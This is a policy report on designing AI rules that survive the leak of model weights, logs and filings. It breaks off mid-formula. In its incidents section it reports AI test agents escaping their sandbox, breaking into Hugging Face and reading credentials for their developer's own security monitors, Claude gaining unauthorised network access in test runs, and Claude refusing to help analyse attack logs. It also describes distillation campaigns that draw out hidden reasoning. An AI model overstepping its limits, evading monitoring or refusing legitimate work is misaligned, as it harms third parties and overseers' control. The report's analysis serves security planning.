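# Designing AI governance on the assumption that weights, logs and filings will leak

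## What zero trust and assume breach mean, and what they ask of AI rules

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system checks each request separately, and never grants access because of where a request comes from or because someone approved an earlier one. It rests on a planning assumption, known as assume breach, that an attacker already has access to part of the system. Designers must therefore keep the damage small, make sure somebody notices it, and have a way to repair it. Both ideas took shape in corporate networks between roughly 2003 and 2020, as companies stopped believing that everything inside their own network was safe.

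Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem for lawmakers. AI developers and the agencies that oversee them keep secret the files that contain trained models, the records of how people use them, and the confidential reports that companies send to government. Some AI rules work only while these things stay secret. If the secrets will eventually leak, it matters which rules would still work afterwards and how hard the others would be to replace.

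A company that runs AI software can also apply zero trust to the software itself, for example by making an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) prove its identity before it opens a database. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference text that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 800-207, lists the authentication of such agents as an open issue and warns that an attacker might trick one into granting access. That is a job for the company's engineers, whereas this report is about designing law on the assumption that leaks will happen. Good engineering reduces leaks but does not eliminate them, since people with legitimate access can leak too.

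### The guarded perimeter

In the 1990s, companies connected their private networks to the internet and put a firewall between the two, a device that lets some kinds of traffic through and blocks the rest. They treated everything behind it as safe. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), Google's account of what it built instead, repeats the usual comparison with a medieval castle that has thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, but where anyone who gets inside can go anywhere.

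Engineers knew about the perimeter's weakness from the start. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace the image of a "crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre" to Bill Cheswick, who used it in 1990 about a gateway he had set up at AT&T. In 1994 a workshop of the Internet Architecture Board reported concerns that firewalls encouraged lax security behind them. The workshop also explained that people used firewalls anyway because guarding one gate was far less work than properly configuring many different machines. The perimeter was therefore a compromise to save administrative work, and later advocates of zero trust have made its builders sound more naive than they were. AI rules that rely on secrecy probably have a similar origin, since keeping one file or report confidential takes less work than the alternatives.

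The compromise got worse as the traffic grew. In 2003 security chiefs, largely in the UK, set up the Jericho Forum to campaign against it. The founders worked for companies such as Royal Mail, BP, the chemicals firm ICI and Standard Chartered Bank. One of them, Paul Simmonds, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the network at the drug company AstraZeneca had 137,000 active addresses inside the perimeter and some 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. Oil companies had to let contractors' data in and send their own staff to work on other firms' premises. Simmonds described the border as a sieve that kept out "the lumps", meaning unskilled attackers. The Forum proposed de-perimeterisation, which meant moving protection from the network's border to each asset.

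The word comes from a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of Royal Mail, and so does the Forum's most useful image. Some cash canisters spray ink over the banknotes when a thief forces them open, so the thief cannot spend the notes. The bank loses the notes too, but it can now put lighter, cheaper machines in more places, and the income from those machines is worth far more than the cash in any one of them. The canister protects the bank by making theft pointless rather than by keeping thieves out, and this kind of protection matters a good deal for AI models.

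### Operation Aurora, BeyondCorp and the NIST tenets

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an intrusion into its corporate systems, part of a campaign that became known as Operation Aurora. Google disclosed the attack in a blog post, *A new approach to China* (2010), which reported that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. The trade publication CIO Dive puts the number of companies hit at more than thirty. According to CIO Dive, which cites the security firm McAfee for the software flaw, the intruders used a hole in Internet Explorer that had no public fix and sent deceptive emails to chosen employees. They then widened their access until they could move freely through their victims' trade secrets.

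BeyondCorp is the system with which Google replaced its own perimeter. An unsigned web page, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, presents it as a response to the Aurora attack. That is plausible, but Google's own paper, by Ward and Beyer, does not mention the attack. They point to phones, cloud services and a mobile workforce, and add only that Google's experience had shown faith in the internal network to be misplaced. In *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019) wrote that the design had eliminated network-based trust from the company's internal networks.

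The name "zero trust" reached the industry through John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester Research, who published two papers on it in 2010 and credited the Jericho Forum in a footnote. NIST's document followed in August 2020, and in May 2021 President Biden gave the heads of federal agencies 60 days to plan for adopting the model. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request, with the least privilege that will do, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Their seven tenets, in plainer words:

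1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication meets the same security standard wherever it originates, the head office included.
3. Access covers one session. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another.
4. A changeable policy decides each request. It takes in the present state of the user, the software and the device, and it may also weigh behaviour, time of day or news of an attack in progress.
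5. The organisation monitors the condition of every device it owns or works with, and trusts none of them by default.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and can come again while the session runs.
7. The organisation collects as much as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses what it learns to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues compare the older model to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then assumed to be trustworthy. Zero trust shrinks that trusted area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects.

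### One request, and one stolen password

Ward and Beyer give the example of an engineer in an airport who wants to open her company's code-review site. On a pure perimeter network, she connects to a VPN, an encrypted tunnel into the company's private network, and types a password. Her laptop then has the same access as one inside the building. The code-review site responds because her request comes from an internal address, and the bug tracker, the file servers and perhaps the payroll system will respond for the same reason.

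BeyondCorp doesn't use a VPN tunnel. The code-review site has a public internet address that leads to an access proxy, a server that stands in front of Google's internal applications. The engineer's laptop presents a certificate that ties it to one entry in the company's inventory of devices. The proxy has not yet identified the user, so it redirects her to a sign-on page, where she gives a password and a second factor, such as a code from a separate device, and receives a short-lived token. Software behind the proxy then checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that her own trust level is high enough, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that the laptop's trust level is high enough, which it may not be if it has missed a recent update. If any check fails, she is denied access, and the checks run again on every request. The same checks would apply at her desk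 in a Google office, because the office network gives a laptop little more than a route to the internet. Passing them does not get her into the finance application, which admits only finance staff on a different class of machine.

Now suppose an intruder has only her password. If the VPN on the perimeter network requires nothing more, he can log in and will meet few barriers to the rest of the company's systems. He can look for a less protected machine, collect more passwords from it, and work his way towards his target. Security engineers call this lateral movement. Under BeyondCorp the password alone would not let him in, because he would also need the second factor and a laptop with a valid certificate. With all three, he could reach only the code-review site and whatever else her role allows.

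Under zero trust, an attacker who takes over an employee's account may still be able to do whatever her role allows, which can be a lot. Rose and colleagues concede that someone with both the credentials and the company laptop of a real human-resources employee may still get into the employee database, and they expect attackers to target accounts that already have access to what they want. At an AI developer, these would be the accounts of people whose jobs involve copying the model. Zero trust reduces the number of accounts worth stealing, but some will remain as long as people need that access to do their jobs.

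### The three working parts of assume breach

As a design method, assume breach means limiting a compromise, detecting it and recovering from it. Narrow permissions, small areas of assumed trust and a separate decision for each resource keep one compromise from reaching more than it must. The four checks on the engineer's request serve this purpose.

To detect intruders, a system can record every request, compare each one with the account's normal pattern and refuse the odd ones. A firewall at the network's edge cannot do this for traffic that never crosses the edge. But an intruder can also read whatever the organisation records. Rose and colleagues point out that stored traffic data becomes a target, and that the tool holding the access policies would let an attacker see which accounts are most worth compromising.

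Recovery means returning to a sound state. In NIST's architecture, the component that grants access can also withdraw it during a session, and the organisation can cut a compromised device off from everything. Staff then reset the password, issue a new certificate, repair the flaw and restore what the intruder damaged. Replacing the password and certificate takes minutes.

The move to zero trust took Google considerable effort. It put a traffic monitor on users' devices that at first only recorded what the new network would have blocked. Users whose traffic was more than 99.9 per cent acceptable over 30 days became candidates for the move. Above 99.99 per cent, the monitor started blocking traffic, and after 30 successful days the device was ready for the new network. Ward and Beyer, writing five years after Aurora, still expected a long tail of old applications that would be hard to move.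 They report no loss of productivity but give no figures for intrusions prevented or contained, so their case for the design rests on its logic, not on measured results. Zero trust also adds a new risk, because a whole company can come to a halt if the component that decides on access goes offline. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of perimeter and zero trust security indefinitely.

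Zero trust and assume breach still include prevention. BeyondCorp encrypts traffic, keeps unknown devices out and requires a password, but its designers no longer rely on any one of these measures to protect the company.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea behind "assume breach" is older than computers. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to capture it without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

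An army can change a key overnight, but redesigning its cipher and retraining its clerks takes much longer, and a design that thousands of people use will not stay secret for long. So the designer makes security depend only on the secrecy of something small and easy to replace. Kerckhoffs did not ask anyone to publish the rest. Keeping the design secret may well delay an attacker by some weeks, and a defender can rightly use that delay, as long as the system stays secure once the attacker learns the design.

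Applying this principle to regulation means asking two questions about any rule: what has to stay secret for the rule to work, and can anyone change that thing once it leaks? A rule depends on secrecy if it stops working when what it keeps confidential becomes known.

### Weights, logs and filings

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers acquired in training. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model to produce output, which is called inference. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Suppose a law requires a developer of the second type to identify its customers before offering them a model that is good at finding software flaws. The rule works because all use of the model passes through the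 developer's servers. But weights can leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did in 2023, when the company meant only approved researchers to have them. If someone copies the file, the developer must still follow the rule, but the rule has no effect on the person with the copy.

Logs are the records a developer keeps of its systems in operation: what users typed, what the model answered, which exchanges an automatic monitor flagged, and which employees or AI agents opened which files. A developer required to screen for customers who want help with a biological weapon might keep the triggers secret so that nobody can word a request to avoid them. Leaked logs would show which requests had set off the monitor and which had gone through, so they would help people evade it, much like the access policies in NIST's example. Some records carry no such risk because their designers meant everyone to read them,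 as with Certificate Transparency, the public register of the certificates that authenticate websites.

Filings are the documents a developer gives a regulator in confidence, such as risk assessments, incident reports and descriptions of security measures. A rule might require a developer to tell an agency about every safeguard that failed in testing and has not yet been fixed. The agency has to keep that list secret because attackers could use it. A leak would also lead other companies to make their next filings as vague as they legally can.

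### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference between passwords and weights is that the owner of a stolen password can reset it, which makes the thief's copy useless. Weights have no expiry date, and a copy runs without permission from any server. Even if the developer trains a new model, the old one will still work on the thief's machines. Kerckhoffs wanted secrecy concentrated in whatever was easiest to replace. A rule that rests on secret weights goes against that principle, because nobody can cancel the weights once they leak.

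Logs and filings fall in between. A developer can change its monitoring triggers, which makes the leaked ones obsolete, and a filing about an open flaw loses most of its danger once the flaw is fixed. But customers' private conversations and trade secrets can't be made secret again after they leak.

Stolen weights cannot be made secret again, so recovery has to mean limiting the harm a copy can do. One way is to make the copy less useful to its holder, as ink does with stolen banknotes. A large model needs many chips to run at scale, and sellers of chips and computing time can refuse to serve a thief they recognise. Another way is to give defenders time to repair the flaws that the model can find. Waiting also helps a little, since newer models will overtake the stolen one and defences will improve, although the stolen model itself gets no weaker. All of these remedies are worse than a password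 reset, so "assume breach" is not a reason to relax security. Preventing the theft of weights justifies more spending than a network engineer would devote to preventing the theft of one password.

The analogy also presupposes an owner who controls the system. BeyondCorp works because Google controls the applications, the device inventory, the staff list and the proxy between them. Rose and colleagues accordingly limit their tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners, since an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on the general public. A developer cannot control access to a stolen model. The thief may live in another country, and his copy sends the developer no logs, so the detection that zero trust relies on ends with the theft. The remaining control lies with others, such as cloud companies, chip makers and foreign governments, each of which needs a reason or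 a duty to act.

Law also changes slowly. An administrator can rewrite an access policy in minutes, but a legislature may need years to amend a statute, and stolen weights can be sent around the world in an afternoon. A statute must therefore specify the response to a leak in advance. For example, it could impose a duty to warn an agency and the major cloud providers, starting on the day a developer has reason to think someone has copied its model.

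## What has leaked from AI developers between 2023 and 2026

Since 2023, outsiders have obtained AI companies' source code, credentials, staff messages and customer records, and several of the break-ins took only hours or days. They have also copied some of the abilities of leading models by sending them millions of requests. Weights have leaked less often. Two developers lost control of weights that they had given to selected outsiders, and one hosting company reported in November 2026 that intruders had reached customers' unfinished models. No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a finished model that it kept on its own servers. There is therefore plenty of evidence for assuming that logs and internal documents will leak, but much less for weights, whose loss would be hardest to repair.

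### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories, whose applications it considered case by case. The licence for the weights barred commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

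The link led to a torrent, a download in which people who fetch a file also pass pieces of it to others, so no single server holds it. One user proposed on Meta's public code page that the company add the link to its instructions to save bandwidth. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or tools for fetching them, including the code-hosting site GitHub and Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets. Takedown notices work against companies with an address and a legal department, but they do little to stop home computers in many countries from sharing a file. Even if every website had complied at once, people who had already downloaded the file would have kept their copies.

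Meta had checked each applicant once and then handed over the whole model for good. Zero-trust security rules out this kind of permanent access, which let a single careless or defiant recipient undo the scheme for everybody. After the first week of March the application process no longer restrained anyone, though the licence probably still restrained companies that feared a lawsuit. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA on laptops. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had weighed the risks of the release. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download, including businesses.

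A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed within days that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, which can help show where a file came from but does not stop anyone from running it. He made light of the loss and suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

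In both cases the developer had let the weights leave its own machines before they leaked, so neither leak is much evidence of how well a developer can guard weights that stay on those machines.

### Hacktron AI at OpenAI

Hacktron AI, a small security firm, started looking for weaknesses at OpenAI on 23 July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Its three researchers used Claude Opus 5, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another organisation's software, then got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through those, an internal code repository. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this took under 72 hours. The researchers submitted one harmless change to prove they had access, then stopped and told OpenAI.

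Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. OpenAI revoked the affected login tokens and sessions. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, reports that the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward, which it said "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse" (the forum software). Nobody has suggested that the researchers reached model weights, though they didn't try to.

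### Cathedral at Anthropic

The security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems while taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders who find flaws. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral only months earlier. Cathedral reported its findings in early October 2026, and The Washington Post published the story on 26 October.

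Cathedral, an AI startup, claims its AI agents hacked Anthropic in less than 12 hours. Its human researchers had already spent a few days failing to break in, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents got in through flaws in other suppliers' business software, of the kind thousands of companies use for sales and personnel. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages on Slack, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

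Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It denied that anyone had reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Post's story, Anthropic took the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed the repairs.

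Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the breach's danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Infobae points out that an alarming report is good advertising for Cathedral, which sells security services to the US government. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong incentive to play down the breach. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He judged them serious and thought that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better.

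Even by Anthropic's account, monitoring did not stop the agents from reading salaries and transcripts. An alarm that goes off while an intruder is reading a document comes too late to keep it secret. Such an alarm could still be very useful for protecting weights, because a very large file takes time to copy.

Infobae's commentary describes each AI laboratory as two companies, one that builds models under tight security and another that pays wages and books meetings with the same tools as any ordinary business. It says intruders got in through the ordinary business but were kept away from the models. The account of how they got in describes 2026 well, but the claim that security kept them from the models is too strong. Hacktron stopped by choice and Cathedral says it held back, so neither seriously tested that security.

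### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. In July 2026 the company was measuring several models' hacking skills, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment it believed was isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which stores software packages for developers, and used it to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to achieve the test's goal. *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, in Business Standard, cites people familiar with the matter who said a talented human would have needed a couple of weeks for the hack.

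The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical account. They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a limited loss of internal datasets and credentials and reports no tampering with its public models.

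The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take over a machine that their test environment ran on, and moved on from there. Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. Rose and colleagues had warned that an organisation's monitoring data would attract attackers, which in this case were the organisation's own software. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that had driven most of the activity, and restricted researchers' access to it.

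OpenAI could do that because it still had the model. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of what its models do without losing the weights. Keeping the weights did not reduce the damage to Hugging Face. A governance scheme that checks only for copied files would miss such a case.

Hugging Face's response to the attack complicates the case for restricting access to powerful models. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that the company's staff first asked Claude models to help analyse the attack logs, and the models refused. The company then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu. This kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company, which would not have been possible with a hosted model.

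### Leaked access and insiders

Outsiders can also gain access to a restricted model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 a small group used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, through one of the company's outside suppliers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group combined the credentials of a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models with details from a breach at another start-up, Mercor. According to the story's anonymous source, the group used the model regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier. Leaked access of this kind undermines rules about who may use a dangerous model, but the developer can end it by cancelling an account.

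People inside a company can obtain its secrets without hacking. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a man whom Infobae describes as an OpenAI engineer, on an accusation of hiding a recorder in a television in an executive meeting room. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, a Bulgarian report, describes the suspect as a Saudi citizen. No court has yet tested these allegations, but if they are true, login checks would not have helped.

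### How abilities leave without a file

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In March 2023, a group at Stanford University showed how little it can cost to distill another developer's model. The group spent less than $500 on 52,000 example exchanges from an OpenAI model and less than $100 on training the smallest LLaMA model with them. The resulting model, Alpaca, did about as well as the OpenAI model in the group's own small test of instruction following.

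The campaigns of 2026 were thousands of times bigger, if the accusers are right. Their main target was reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Developers try to hide these steps from customers because they are more useful for training other models than the answer alone. In a threat-intelligence report summarised by Infobae, Anthropic accuses seven laboratories based in China of covertly extracting Claude's abilities for their own models, and gives totals for five of them.

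| Firm | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July | more than 3,500 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | more than 3.4 million | June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | no dates | 1,500 |

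The totals come to about 190 million exchanges, roughly four fifths of them from Alibaba. Anthropic says that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into training data for its Qwen models. At the peak, Alibaba's operators sent almost three million requests a day, an average of about 850 from each of 3,500 accounts. A busy software company could plausibly send 850 requests a day, which is partly why checking each customer separately might not catch the campaign.

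Of the other two accused firms, SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data suppliers, and MiniMax allegedly set up a front company with no visible link to itself. There might therefore be no suspicious account in either firm's name.

Some of the traffic came from real people who thought they were using a different model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from Moonshot's model, Kimi. It accuses DeepSeek of something similar. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anybody told the customers. The forwarded conversations contained names, email addresses and corporate data, so the operation that extracted Claude's abilities also put private conversations in Anthropic's records.

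Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation about a campaign that began on 1 July 2026 and surged late in the month. OpenAI said the operators manipulated the model into showing its hidden reasoning to the person making the request. It stressed that they broke no encryption, entered no database and read no stored conversations. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not say whether a single actor was behind all of it.

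In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA) accused six firms based in China of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) adds that the agencies alleged the Chinese government may have known.

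Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, so its totals are probably sound. It is harder to establish who sent the requests, and the accusing companies have published more of their conclusions about that than of their evidence. They also compete with the firms they accuse. The government's warning is not fully independent, since OpenAI says it passes its findings to officials. Neither Infobae's account nor Asianet Newsable's includes a reply from any accused firm, so the accusations in those accounts are uncontested and untested.

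Nobody knows how much ability the campaigns transferred. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* notes that US officials have called distillation "stealing", but acknowledges that it is unknown how much of Kimi's advanced abilities came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. A student model learns to imitate its teacher on the kinds of question that somebody thought to ask, so it does not become a copy, and even 151 million exchanges are only a sample of the teacher's behavior.

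Any ability that does pass from Anthropic's model to Kimi can spread further, though. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that a user who runs an open-weight model on private hardware can remove its safety constraints. An ability that Anthropic had offered only under supervision could therefore end up, in weaker form, on anyone's machine with no supervision. Even a law that protected weights perfectly would not prevent this, because no one would have stolen a file.

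Prevention still helped. Anthropic says that Zhipu first targeted the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Since then Anthropic has blocked the accounts, improved its detection and begun to show customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original.

### Whether anyone has stolen weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a group of experts, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks presumably do not count as thefts, because in both cases the weights leaked through people the developer had given them to.

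A year later the statement needs a qualification because of breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and helps them train their own versions. On 6 October 2026 intruders used stolen internal credentials to reach secrets that a few customers had stored with the company. Its first notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that they had reached account or model data. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider where Fireworks kept its research and development machines, and the next day they moved from there into those machines. What they reached included billing records, datasets and other AI-related data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

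Fireworks AI's updated notice of 9 November was more specific. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the compromised data included unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg story, also mentions "partially created" models. Inc. Russia lists weights among the compromised data without further detail.

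The intruders had unauthorised access to weights at Fireworks, and at least some reports say that data left its systems, but it is unclear whether anyone copied the weights whole or could use them. Since Fireworks specialises in open models, the files were probably customers' adaptations of models that anyone could already download. The intruders seem to have wanted something else, as investigators tied them to a trade in stolen access to AI models, which thieves resell while the victim pays the bill. Weights have therefore now been involved in a confirmed breach, though apparently not as its target. As of December 2026, the narrower claim about leading developers' finished models still stands as far as public reports go.

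Public reports are an unreliable guide to what has been stolen, because a theft appears in them only if someone notices it and discloses it. If the chance of both happening is *q*, the chance that the public has heard of none of *n* separate thefts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* were 20 per cent, five thefts would leave no public trace about a third of the time. If *q* were 90 per cent, the chance that even two thefts had both stayed hidden would be only 1 per cent. These values of *q* are illustrative, because nobody has measured it, but they show that an absence of reported thefts is strong evidence that few occurred only if detection and disclosure are good.

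The record on detection is mixed. Hugging Face noticed its intruders itself, and Fireworks detected the October intrusion into its development machines on the same day. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents using Artifactory in unexpected ways as early as May and causing an outage there in early July, before the break-in. James relays a report that OpenAI then took ten days to tell Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it.

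Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's incident became public. In 141,006 past test runs, dating back to April, it found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' networks, as Defense One (2026) reports. Anthropic had arranged these tests and could search the records, but it missed the unauthorised access until it had a reason to check. An intrusion by a foreign intelligence service would probably be harder to detect, because the service would try much harder not to leave a trace.

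In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and, according to GZERO Media, gained access to company secrets. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had raised security worries with the board, says the company fired him for doing so. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* reports that OpenAI denies this and disputes his description of its security.

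The known cases are also heavily weighted towards people with a reason to disclose them. The public heard about LLaMA and Miqu because the leakers published them, and Hacktron and Cathedral wanted credit. A spy who copied a model, or a criminal with a private buyer, would want neither publicity nor credit. None of the known intruders into AI developers in 2026 was a state service, the kind of attacker at the top of RAND's SL1 to SL5 scale of security levels for model weights.

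Some evidence suggests that weights have not been stolen. Anthropic accuses Alibaba and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to question Claude, which they probably would not have needed if they had a working copy. If the accusations are true, they are mild evidence that neither firm had a stolen copy up to July 2026. They are weaker evidence about a government agency, which might keep a stolen model to itself. Anthropic has also flatly denied that Cathedral reached model weights, and a false denial would be legally dangerous for a company about to sell shares. Copying a leading model would require moving an enormous file out of a building where people may be monitoring network traffic.

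An undetected theft is possible, but there is no good public evidence that one has happened. Lawmakers planning for one can't rely on past frequency and have to consider how the risk accumulates over time. If each of five leading developers had a 3 per cent risk of having a model stolen in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. The annual risk could be lower than 3 per cent, and it could fall as security improves. But even at 0.5 per cent a year, the chance over ten years would be about 22 per cent, which is high for an event that nobody can reverse.

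## Limits on how fast weights can leave a data centre

How far a developer can lower the yearly risk of theft depends mostly on who is trying to steal the model. A hobbyist is far easier to keep out than a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, therefore defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 routes to a model's weights, from cracked passwords to an armed break-in, and estimates which attackers could manage each.

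### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and criminals who attack everyone at once | Login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
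| SL4 | Leading state services, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND expects attackers to get through some defences, so it asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The scale is mostly about prevention, but it already includes many measures based on assuming a breach. RAND asks for zero trust from SL1 to SL4, in a stricter form at each level, and a developer at SL3 must assume that attackers have unexpected access.

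In 2024 RAND judged that security level 5 (SL5), the top of its scale, was not yet possible. It did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected developers to need help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

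Anthropic's public documents describe its security by the attackers it is meant to stop and do not claim a RAND level. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", which Anthropic expects its current measures to meet. Those measures follow its own ASL-3 standard, which covers skilled attackers without state backing and is not the same as RAND's SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes security at the leading developers as broadly equivalent to SL3. It also quotes a rule in OpenAI's safety framework that models at or near the "Critical" capability threshold need extra security during development, even if OpenAI never releases them, but says the details are vague or missing.

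*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably falls short of even its own standard, because Claude's weights go to many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is an outsider's estimate, inferred at least partly from the list of Amazon regions that offer Claude. The difficulty is real, though, because a developer has to protect every copy of its weights.

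*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer might reach SL5, the top security level. It is a preliminary draft for a non-profit task force that wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main example of a developer that needs such protection is one whose models can almost do AI research without people. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its own models will reach that point as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a broad hardening of its systems is July 2027. If models do reach that point in early 2027 and SL5 becomes available on the task force's schedule, the most valuable models will exist a year or more before anyone can give them SL5 protection.

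### A cap on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, is for the day when an intruder has already reached the weights. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the idea goes back to a 2024 proposal by a researcher named Greenblatt, and RAND put hardware limits on output into SL4 the same year. It relies on the fact that weights are very large and written answers are very small. The reasoning in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) is that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. It makes no difference whether the intruder is a spy, an employee or an AI model that is trying to copy itself. The time a thief needs is:

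time to steal = size of the weights ÷ permitted outflow

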